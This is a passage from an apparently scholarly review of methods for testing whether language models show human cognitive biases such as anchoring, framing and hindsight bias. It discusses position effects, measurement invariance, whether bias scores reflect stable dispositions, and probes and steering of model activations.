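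Free-text answers avoid labels. Huang asked the models to state a decision in their own words, and two other models then classified it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The decisions also correlated well with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas (median 0.87). Reversing the order of the classifiers' options, which tests whether they too have a position bias, changed no clear decision.

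This is probably the best of the three for a current reasoning model, though some ordering remains. The disease problem has to describe one programme before the other even if the prompt lists no answers, so the researcher should still counterbalance the order of the descriptions. Tests that ask for a number, as most anchoring experiments do, have no options to reorder.

### When the order effect is the finding

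People show response habits too. Survey respondents favour options near the start of a printed list, and Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for the human tendency to agree. A researcher comparing a model with people may therefore prefer to keep the original format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* does this in its main analysis, giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered, and checks for position and label bias separately.

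People and models can have different response biases even when they see the same prompt. If people lean slightly towards the first option and a model leans strongly towards "B", the same fixed order distorts the two results by different amounts and perhaps in opposite directions. Counterbalancing the order for both people and models is safer. It also allows a direct comparison of their order effects, which interests anyone who wants to use models in place of survey participants. For that purpose, the researcher has to show that the model's preference follows an option's place in the list rather than its label. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favoured "A" when it was no longer at the top, which differs from the human preference for early options.

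An order effect is a finding in its own right when the order is part of the task, although in a framing experiment it is only a source of error. Suppose a company has a model compare two job applicants and always lists them by date of application. If the model favours the first, early applicants get an advantage unrelated to merit, and averaging over both orders would make the system look fairer than it is. The researcher should test the order that the company uses and report the advantage as the result.

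## Whether a model's error is the human bias

A model may make the same mistake as people without having the same bias, even if the researcher has written new items, varied the wording and counterbalanced the answers. The model may have reached the mistake by another process, or its answer may be reasonable given the information it has. Psychologists also calibrated many of their tests on people, so the same score may not measure the same property in a model.

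### Mistakes that people rarely make

If a model shares a human bias, its wrong answers should mostly be the ones that people give. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) checked this in seven now-outdated models. Their twelve tasks were nine classic ones, including the Linda problem and Wason's card task, and three versions that other researchers had rewritten to be easier for people. They ran each task ten times per model and counted a wrong answer as human-like only if it showed the bias that the task is meant to reveal. The answer counts in this table are calculated from their published proportions.

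| Model | Right | Wrong, the usual human mistake | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, only 80 of the models' 419 wrong answers, about one in five, were the usual human mistakes. But people make unusual mistakes too, and the researchers collected no human answers to compare with. The reflection problems that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote allow a comparison, though on different tasks. The intuitive answer made up 89% of people's wrong answers, 84% of GPT-3's and 37% of ChatGPT-3.5's. So on those problems GPT-3 mostly made the human mistake, while ChatGPT-3.5, which was more accurate, usually made other mistakes.

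A model can give the usual human answer with an argument that few people would make. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people think it makes no difference because two doors are left. Llama 2 7B also answered that it makes no difference, but its explanation was that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, and that the outcome was therefore the same either way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classed this answer as not human-like, but a study that recorded only the final answer would have counted it as the human error. Of Bard's 71 correct answers, 28 also came with faulty reasoning. Classifying answers by their explanations is uncertain too, because a written explanation may not describe how the model arrived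 at its answer.

A better test of the process is to make a change that helps people and see whether it also helps the model. Four of the tasks came in two versions, one of which people find easier. The models generally did better on the easier version of only one task, which involved interpreting a positive AIDS test, and the Llama 2 models did not improve even there. This suggests that the models' errors had different causes from people's, but contamination could also explain it. GPT-4's answers mentioned the Monty Hall problem by name in nine of ten runs of the classic version and in none of the easier version, so it may have learned the solution only to the classic one. A fair comparison would need new items in both versions.

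*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) applies a similar test to seven newer models, varying how much they reason. It reports that the models' answers moved in the human direction for anchoring and in the opposite direction for every other type of bias, except for an availability effect in a reasoning version of Qwen3. An error in the opposite direction can't be the human bias, although a paper that reported only the size of the error might present it as that bias.

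No amount of reasoning reduced the models' anchoring, which counts against the idea that they anchored because they failed to check a first impression. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because people can't easily reason their way out of anchoring either. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered the anchoring score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, and the reduction narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Psychologists have had some success reducing anchoring by asking people to think of reasons why the anchor is wrong, so researchers could give models that instruction on the same items and compare the reductions.

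Researchers can also look for the process inside the model. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) divides the prompt into parts and estimates how much the part containing the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer. This can confirm that the anchor influenced the output, but not that it did so as it would in a person. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces the components that carry the anchor's influence and describes how these pathways vary between model families and with instruction tuning. If two language models can produce a similar shift through different processes, a similar shift in a model and a person is very weak evidence that they share a process.

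### When the anchor is the best information available

An answer that would be a mistake for one respondent can be sensible for another with less information. In Bose's anchoring test, the anchor did not affect gpt-oss-120B's answers when the model could recall the fact, but its answers nearly matched the anchor when the quantity was invented. Bose called this pattern mechanical in earlier drafts, but now gives equal weight to the interpretation that using the anchor as the estimate was arguably rational, because the prompt contained no other information about the invented quantity.

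A simple statistical model shows how much influence an anchor should have. Suppose a respondent's own best guess is *m*, with a typical error of τ, and the respondent treats the anchor *a* as a report of the true value with a typical error of σ. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = w\,a + (1 - w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

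Only *a* changes between the two anchoring conditions, so the estimates differ by *w* times the distance between the anchors, and the anchoring index equals *w*. The table gives this ideal index for some invented cases.

| What the respondent knows | What the anchor is | Ideal index |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain (τ = 10) | A rough report (σ = 100) | 0.01 |
| Has some idea (τ = 100) | A rough report (σ = 100) | 0.50 |
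| Has almost no idea (τ = 1,000) | A rough report (σ = 100) | 0.99 |
| Any of these | A random number | 0 |

An index of 1 is not always worse than an index of 0.4. The index of 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment shows a human error because a random number should have had no influence. The indices near 0 and 1 for gpt-oss-120B are what we would expect either from an ideal respondent who took the anchors for rough reports or from a model that copies any available number when it has no answer of its own. People rely partly on an anchor when they have partial knowledge, but Bose's test had no items on which the model had partial knowledge. He suggests separating bias from sensible use of the anchor with items on which the model's knowledge varies by degrees, but has not yet run them.

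This also makes average scores misleading. A test with equal numbers of known facts and invented quantities would give gpt-oss-120B an average index of about 0.48 in the blind condition without a persona. This is almost the same as the human figure of 0.49 that Bose uses, even though the model never showed the partial reliance typical of people. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares models with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6 and concludes that most of them anchor at least as much as people do. The comparison describes the size of the shifts, but it can't show that the models and people made the same kind of error.

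### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

Researchers can separate error from sensible use of an anchor by keeping the number the same and changing its stated source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this with 50 factual questions, 30 from the dataset behind *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* and 20 new ones. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same anchor to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in another. The models also answered each question without an anchor.

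The true values ranged widely in size, so Jhang measured shifts as ratios, using natural logarithms:

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

Values of 0 and 1 mean the same as in the ordinary index. Jhang then defined selectivity as the difference between the indices for the two sources:

$$S = AI_{\text{informative}} - AI_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

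Suppose the true value is 600, so the anchors are 900 and 400. A model estimates 630 and 570 after the random numbers, and 800 and 450 after the same numbers from the reliable source. (The estimates are invented.) Its indices are

$$AI_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{\ln(630/570)}{\ln(900/400)} \approx 0.12, \qquad AI_{\text{informative}} = \frac{\ln(800/450)}{\ln(900/400)} \approx 0.71$$

and its selectivity is about 0.59. A model that copies every number would have a selectivity of 0, because both indices would be 1. A model that knows the answer and ignores both anchors would also have a selectivity of 0. Researchers therefore have to read selectivity together with the indices.

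The next table gives the results when the models answered with a single number. The brackets contain 95% intervals, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | Index, random number | Selectivity | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 [−0.16, 0.09] | 0.46 [0.29, 0.66] | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 [−0.07, 0.10] | 0.47 [0.34, 0.61] | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 [−0.05, 0.18] | 0.18 [0.04, 0.31] | 0.22 |
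| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 [0.01, 0.07] | −0.03 [−0.24, 0.12] | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 [−0.94, 0.98] | −0.04 [−1.29, 1.10] | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 [−0.23, 2.23] | −1.32 [−2.83, 0.06] | −0.37 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to using the numbers sensibly. On average, a random number hardly moved their estimates, but the same number from a reliable source moved them almost half as far as the anchors. The second result makes the first more informative because it shows that a number could change at least some of their estimates. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning barely responded to either source, so we can't tell whether it resisted the random numbers or had already learned the answers.

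The results for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B are too uncertain to interpret. Qwen3-8B's interval includes zero, although its index of 0.95 looks like copying. The main analysis used one answer per question and condition. A model that guesses 100 one time and 1,000 another would therefore score about 2.8 or −2.8 on that item even if the anchors had no effect.

Only a few of these comparisons were confirmatory tests, and none of the selectivity results was. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer 80% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could answer 70%. Jhang then removed the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings from the preregistered list because these models could answer too many of the questions. The remaining tests found no significant anchoring on random numbers in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120B. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the interval ends just below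 0.10, the smallest effect Jhang had decided to treat as meaningful, so a large effect on these items is unlikely. Jhang rightly warns that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect.

Selectivity also doesn't measure accuracy. Both numbers from the reliable source were wrong, so a model that already knew the answer should have ignored them. We also can't tell whether 0.43 was the right amount of influence, because that depends on how uncertain the model was about each question. Researchers could roughly estimate this uncertainty by asking each question many times without an anchor and measuring the spread of the answers. If a model uses anchors sensibly, its index should rise with this spread for the reliable source but stay near zero for the random generator. If it has a bias like the human one, the index should rise with the spread for random numbers too. Giving people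 the same questions would show how closely the model's pattern matches theirs.

The prompts also made the task easier by stating that the number was random. Nobody labels the irrelevant numbers in a loan application, so a model could pass Jhang's test and still fail to work out which numbers matter there.

The same approach works for other biases. People tend to favour an option that is already in place or preselected, which can be sensible if someone had a good reason for choosing it. Jhang told the models that the label marking an option this way was random and that switching cost nothing. The label then shifted the average judgment by less than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in all six configurations, whereas advice from an informed adviser shifted it by more than 5.

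In a hindsight experiment, the models learned how a situation had turned out and then estimated how likely that outcome had been beforehand. People in such experiments tend to give higher estimates than they would have given without knowing the outcome. When Jhang instructed the models to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were 2.3 points lower than its estimates made without knowing the outcome. Without the instruction, they were about 46 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.2 points lower with the instruction and 0.8 points higher without it. A researcher who omitted the instruction could report a large hindsight bias in GPT-6.1 Sol, but the model may just have interpreted the question as allowing it to use everything it had been told.

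### Tests calibrated on people

Even a model's clear error may not measure what the same error measures in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this objection most strongly in "Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests". They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean what it means in a person.

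Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. Psychologists define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, and give them to a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. They keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. The resulting score has a known meaning for members of that population, which doesn't include language models. The trait may also make no sense for a model, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

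Researchers can test part of this objection by checking for measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. A common model of the answer to question *i* is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, α*ᵢ* is the answer expected when ξ is zero, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. The loading λ*ᵢ* is the amount by which the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Measurement invariance requires that, for every group *g*,

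$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where *F* is the distribution of answers. In other words, respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose α is 1 for both people and models, but λ is 0.8 for people and 0.2 for models. A person and a model that both have a trait level of 3 will give average answers of 3.4 and 1.6. A researcher who applies the human values to the model's answer will infer a trait level of 0.75 instead of 3.

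Sühr and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a personality question about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the question had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run.

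This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while the runs of GPT-4 differ mostly through random sampling from one model. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that runs in which GPT-4 adopted different personas also failed the test. The study of 56 models by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff provides better evidence because it treats each model as one respondent. It found that agreement with a trait and agreement with its opposite rose together.

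A human-like average cannot replace this check. On a five-point personality scale, human averages are often near the midpoint of 3. A model that answers 4 to every item also scores 3 on a trait if half the items are reverse-scored, because a 4 on those items counts as a 2. Sühr and colleagues argue that a good test of a theory is one the theory would probably fail if it were false. Comparing averages is a poor test by this standard, as the average anchoring index for known and invented quantities also shows.

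The objection applies to some bias experiments more than others. A random number should not affect anyone's estimate, so a researcher can find that it moved a model's estimates without calibrating anything on people. But comparing the size of the effect with the human one requires the items to work the same way for both. Psychologists usually choose anchoring questions that most people can't answer precisely. If a model knows the answers, it will have a lower anchoring index than a person, even if both would be equally susceptible when uncertain. Ranking models by their average index has the same problem when some know more of the answers than others.

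Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for AI systems instead. Researchers would look for traits on which models actually differ, decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and calibrate the test on a sample of models they can justify. For instance, they could measure how much weight a model gives to irrelevant numbers, rather than "anchoring bias", and calibrate the items to what models know. They could also change a model's training or prompt to see whether the score changes as the theory predicts, which is seldom possible with people.

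AI-specific tests have their own problems. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few originals, so it is unclear what a representative sample would be. New models may also make the calibration obsolete. Until researchers solve these problems, a well-controlled experiment designed for humans may be more useful than a test whose meaning nobody has established.

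### Studying behaviour without assuming a human mechanism

Hagendorff and colleagues defend a more permissive approach in *Machine Psychology*. They agree that questionnaires are unreliable, and would treat a personality score as a property of a model under a particular system prompt. They place more trust in experiments whose expected results depend on whether the respondent has the property being tested. Such an experiment needs controls that rule out other explanations of the expected behaviour. Failing the test doesn't always mean the property is absent, since people who understand arithmetic still make mistakes in easy sums.

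Hagendorff and colleagues also reject the idea that a psychological term is legitimate only if it refers to a known mechanism. Psychologists usefully explain human behaviour with terms that don't correspond to specific patterns of brain activity. They argue that the same can be true of language models, whose inner workings are often too complex to explain their behaviour directly. They admit that such terms can mislead the public about what a machine can do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that human tests are a suitable way to evaluate a language model if its purpose is to produce human-like language. This argument is less convincing, because a model can write like a person without making judgments in the same way.

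The argument about mechanisms is sound, but a psychological term is justified only if it predicts new behaviour. The word "impulsive", for example, fitted GPT-3's answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test but not its play in Binz and Schulz's spaceship game. "Anchoring bias" likewise implies more than a shift in one experiment. If the term is used in its human sense, random numbers should influence a model most when it is uncertain, and only partly. Researchers can test both predictions without taking a position on the mechanism.

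The two positions agree on more claims than their titles suggest. The table shows how each applies to four claims about anchoring, listed roughly in the order of Lin's levels.

| Claim about a model | If human tests don't transfer to AI | If machine psychology is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Random numbers shifted its estimates on these items." | Survives | Survives |
| "It gives weight to irrelevant numbers when it is uncertain." | Survives if researchers validate a test of this on models | Survives if the controls are good and the claim predicts new cases |
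| "It is as susceptible to anchoring as the average person." | Fails unless the items work the same way in models and people | Survives only as a comparison of effects on the same items, with matched knowledge |
| "It anchors for the same reason as people." | Fails without separate evidence about the process | Also needs that evidence, because similar behaviour can have different causes |

Sühr and colleagues disagree most with Hagendorff and colleagues about the second claim. Sühr and colleagues would have researchers establish a new construct before interpreting the score, while Hagendorff and colleagues would let them start from the human construct and revise it as results come in. For an engineer checking a loan system, this choice matters less than whether the claim holds for new loan applications. Neither approach requires the system to share a human mechanism.

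## Whether a bias score describes a stable disposition

An engineer can use a model's score on a set of vignettes to predict whether it will anchor on new loan applications only if the score reflects a disposition. A disposition is a lasting tendency that appears across wordings, settings and occasions. Saying "this model has anchoring bias" implies a disposition, even if the experiment only recorded how the model answered a few prompts.

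### What a disposition claim predicts

If a model has a disposition to anchor, its anchoring index should stay about the same when a researcher rewrites the items with new names and numbers, when the test comes in a new conversation or halfway through a long one, and when the system prompt casts the model as a financial adviser instead of a general assistant. The model should also anchor in ordinary work that isn't presented as a test, such as assessing a loan file that contains an irrelevant number.

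A disposition can be real even if it appears only under certain conditions. Glass is fragile although it breaks only when something hits it, and a model that anchors only when it doesn't know the answer could still have a real disposition to anchor. But researchers have to state the condition before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can explain away any failed prediction by saying the condition wasn't met.

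Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 tests none of these predictions. When a person retakes a test after a month, their mood, memory and surroundings have changed, so a similar score shows that the tendency survived those changes. Nothing changes between two runs at temperature 0. A model that chose the sure option in the disease-framing problem whenever the prompt had an even number of letters would give the same answer a thousand times in a row, despite having no attitude to risk. A model with a strong general preference for sure options would do the same, so identical answers can't be used to distinguish the two.

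Sampling at a higher temperature shows more of the answers a model can give to one prompt, but not how it answers other prompts. This is why Löhn and colleagues, in their review of psychological tests on language models, call for rephrased tests or several items that measure the same thing.

### Seven requirements and an audit of 25 studies

Löhn and colleagues adapted seven requirements from professional standards for psychological testing and rated 25 studies on each. The table shows how many studies received each rating. "Acted" means that a study's researchers made an appropriate effort or ran a relevant check, even if the result was poor.

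| Requirement | What it asks for | Acted | Only discussed it | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable scores across repeats or equivalent forms | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Validity | Evidence that the test measures its construct | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Suitability | A format that the model can process and answer | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-disclosure | No test material in the training data | 9 | 7 | 9 |
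| Validity for every model | Separate evidence for each model in a comparison | 2 of 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Validity of translations | Evidence that the translated test still works | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Transparent use | A complete, reproducible procedure | 21 | 2 | 2 |

No study provided evidence that it met every applicable requirement. The ratings were generous, because any evidence earned the top grade. Only two studies fully met the transparency requirement, mostly because the others used commercial models that the provider could withdraw. Nine studies changed the test items to avoid contamination, but only one showed that its new items worked like the old ones.

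The audit is now dated, because its 25 studies are from June 2022 to September 2023 and 17 of them tested only GPT-3 or its successors. Löhn and colleagues also agreed on the ratings in joint meetings, so the ratings have no independent check. But changing a few disputed ratings would not alter the main pattern in the table, which is that researchers almost always made sure the model could take the test but seldom checked what its score meant.

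Even a study that met all seven requirements might not establish a disposition. Evidence of validity can come from experts who judge the items or from agreement between two tests, so a researcher could meet the requirements without observing the model outside a test. Löhn and colleagues consider one personality study the most comprehensive because it required test results to agree with behaviour in other tasks.

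### Test scores and behaviour in ordinary tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) provide the closest direct check of that agreement. They gave 17 models three questionnaires and paired each questionnaire with a task that a user might set.

| Construct | Questionnaire | Ordinary task | Behaviour scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Use of gender-stereotyped words |
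| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | Better-off areas for white users than for Black users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on realistic dilemmas | Advice that affirms a value, such as care or authority |

The models were Centaur, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered every item separately, in five runs at its default temperature.

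To test reliability, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase the items and corrected the rephrased versions by hand. They gave both versions to the models and to 150 people in the United States. Most models were as consistent as people by this comparison, but the standard was low. A model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among the human participants. If human consistency follows a bell curve, a model could be less consistent than 99% of people and still pass.

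Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B to only 28% on the racism test. Random answers on a five-point scale would agree 20% of the time. Even replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark changed some answers, although most models kept at least 75% of their answers. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

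Scores on the different tests correlated roughly as psychologists would expect. Across models, sexism scores rose with racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), and benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of protection, rose with respect for authority (0.43). Hostile sexism fell as concern for fairness rose (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.49 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so none of these is strong evidence alone. Models from the same family are also not independent. Still, all three correlations had the predicted sign, and a general tendency to choose high numbers would not explain the negative one.

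If we stopped there, the tests would look fairly respectable. But the scores did not predict behaviour in the ordinary tasks. For the racism and sexism tests, the correlations with behaviour were negative, and for morality they were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and kindness. Within several model families, the larger models scored lower on the racism test but showed more racial difference in their housing recommendations. (Centaur could not follow the instructions for these tasks, so the comparison covers 16 models.)

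This result may support only a narrow conclusion. Each construct was tested with only one ordinary task, and a model may describe women as warm because such words are common in reference letters, not because it endorses the statements on a sexism questionnaire. The correlations also compare models with each other, so they are uninformative if the models hardly differ on either measure. Still, using these questionnaires to pick the model with the least biased letters or housing advice would have worked no better than chance, and perhaps worse.

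Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger safety training, whereas a request for a letter does not. The fixed answer format may also matter, because people seldom ask a chatbot to rate a statement from 1 to 5.

### From attitude questionnaires to bias experiments

Bias experiments should have an advantage over questionnaires here. If a questionnaire asks a model to rate statements about women, a researcher still has to infer how the model will write about them. An anchoring vignette elicits a small sample of the behaviour itself, by having the model estimate a number after seeing an irrelevant one. It is also less likely to trigger responses learned in safety training, because the anchor is not a sensitive topic.

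A model may have learned the solution to a textbook vignette such as the Linda problem, just as it has learned to reject a sexist statement. In both cases, it answers the test well but may not do as well on an unfamiliar task. The gap between a model's behavior on the test and in ordinary work could therefore be largest for the most famous items.

Tasks that require a choice are not necessarily more trustworthy than questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk by their share of reverse-keyed items, for which the opposite answer indicates the trait. When almost all items were keyed in the same direction, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. When the two directions were balanced, the correlation fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, the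 consistency of answers correlated with the share of reversed items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

Most of the models' apparent consistency therefore came from favouring one end of the scale or one label. These response habits were stronger on the risk measures (0.51 on average) than on the personality measures (0.30).

A direct check for anchoring would follow Jung and colleagues' design. A researcher would measure several models' anchoring indices on new vignettes, then measure how much the same models' estimates shift when an irrelevant number in a credit file, such as its reference number, is high rather than low. If the true correlation between the two measures were 0.5, the researcher would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of a significant result. An engineer with only one model could instead test whether its estimates also shift with the irrelevant number in the files.

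### More favourable results

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B a survey of 13 statements about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. Psychologists have validated such surveys on people many times. Li and colleagues report that the models' answers generally met the usual criteria: answers correlated within each topic, they did not correlate across topics, and the pattern resembled the human one. Llama 2 fell short on the first criterion.

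But their method made coherent answers likely whether or not the model had any lasting attitude. Changing the temperature or the random seed produced too little variety, so a program chose a statement at random and gave it a random score from 1 to 7. The model then rated the remaining statements in random order, with all earlier answers in the prompt.

Suppose the program starts with "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable" and a hypothetical score of 2. The model then continues a survey by someone who dislikes recommendations, so it is likely to give similar statements low scores. If the starting score were 7, it would be likely to give them high scores. Much of the variation between runs therefore comes from the random start. If the model had a stable opinion of Amazon, it would return to that opinion whatever the first answer was, and the method would produce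 much less variety.

*AI Psychometrics* doesn't meet the same standard as the study of reference letters and housing advice. All 13 statements are positive, so the survey can't separate attitude from a habit of agreeing. The outcome it predicts, the intention to buy, is another set of answers in the same survey. The results are decent evidence that the models have learned how people's answers are related, which would help someone simulate survey participants, but they are little evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

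*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives better evidence of something stable. In repeated tests in several languages, the answers helped identify the model that gave them, and models from the same provider could differ. Identification worked less well across languages than within one, so the profiles depended partly on the prompt. A recognisable profile also isn't necessarily a psychological trait, because a model that always leans towards high numbers would be easy to recognise too.

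*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports relatively stable profiles, with personality scores more stable than psychiatric symptom scores. It does not compare these profiles with behaviour outside the questionnaires, and it warns that stable responses need not reflect stable internal states.

### How an earlier message shifts the next score

Most bias experiments present a vignette as the first message in a conversation, but real requests often come after other messages. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how much those earlier messages matter. They took nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, with up to 300 scenarios for each, and presented every scenario in three ways. The first had no earlier message. In the second, the user began by describing the situation and making a neutral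 remark, and the model replied. The third was the same except that the user's remark showed a human bias, such as excessive optimism about a deadline.

If *m* is the bias score for a scenario on Malberg and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1, the total shift has two parts:

$$\underbrace{|m_{\text{biased}}| - |m_{\text{none}}|}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{|m_{\text{neutral}}| - |m_{\text{none}}|}_{\text{any message}} + \underbrace{|m_{\text{biased}}| - |m_{\text{neutral}}|}_{\text{biased content}}$$

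Without the neutral condition, a researcher could mistake the effect of having any conversation for the effect of the user's bias. The table gives the average size of the bias score in each condition.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 | +0.022 |
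| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 | +0.040 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | +0.030 |

A neutral message raised the average in seven of the eight models, by a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B. In most of them, the average was lower with a biased message than with a neutral one. The models also did not adopt the user's particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the content effect was about the same when the user's bias matched the one under test (−0.020) as when it did not (−0.026).

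The type of bias tested mattered more. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, was the only bias that an earlier message strengthened in every model. Changing the message's content had almost no effect on anchoring or confirmation bias.

The higher averages may not mean more bias. They are calculated from the size of each score without its direction, so random variation can raise them, as it did in Malberg and colleagues' own study. An extra message may therefore have made the models' answers more erratic instead of more biased. Weerasekara and colleagues report whether the size of the score rose or fell, but the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

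The averages give some support to the claim that a bias score describes a stable disposition, although many scores changed in individual scenarios. The three highest-scoring models stayed in the same order after a biased message, and the rank correlation between the first and third columns is 0.69 across all eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the neutral message for a biased one changed the size of the score in 57% of cases (larger in 26.4%, smaller in 30.6%), but the average moved by only 0.035. An average over thousands of scenarios may therefore describe a model reasonably well and still be of little use for predicting its next answer.

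### Looking for a lasting bias inside the model

A model's weights do not change between conversations, so something in the model is certainly lasting. It is harder to tell whether this is as general as a name like "anchoring bias" suggests. *CogBias* investigates the question by examining activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer between prompt and answer, in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

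The method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to sort activations into two groups. In a first attempt, both groups of prompts contained something that could trigger a bias, and one group also included an instruction to think carefully. The probe sorted them with over 99% accuracy, but only because it had detected the added instruction. In the final version, both groups therefore contained advice about a heuristic, described as reliable in one group and unreliable in the other. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy.

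This control is better, but the two groups still contain opposite advice, so a probe could learn to recognise the advice without finding anything that causes bias when no advice is present. A probe would be more convincing if it were trained on the activations that precede answers to ordinary anchoring vignettes and could then predict anchored answers in new vignettes and loan files.

*CogBias* also reports an attempt to change the models' behaviour. The researchers computed a direction **v** from the average difference between the two groups and subtracted it from the activations **h** while the model was answering:

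$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, the change reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. The gap should have been much larger if **v** represented a particular bias. A direction from one family of biases also worked nearly as well on another family (a reduction of 0.13, against 0.14 within the same family).

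The paper interprets this as evidence of a broad internal structure related to bias. General disruption of the model seems at least as likely, because a model that no longer processes the prompt properly may also stop responding to the anchor. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its scores on other benchmarks by 19 points, which fits that explanation, although Llama's scores barely changed. The evidence for a lasting internal bias is therefore much weaker than the probe's accuracy suggests. The directions also did not transfer between the two models, since a probe from one was right only 49.7% of the time on the other.

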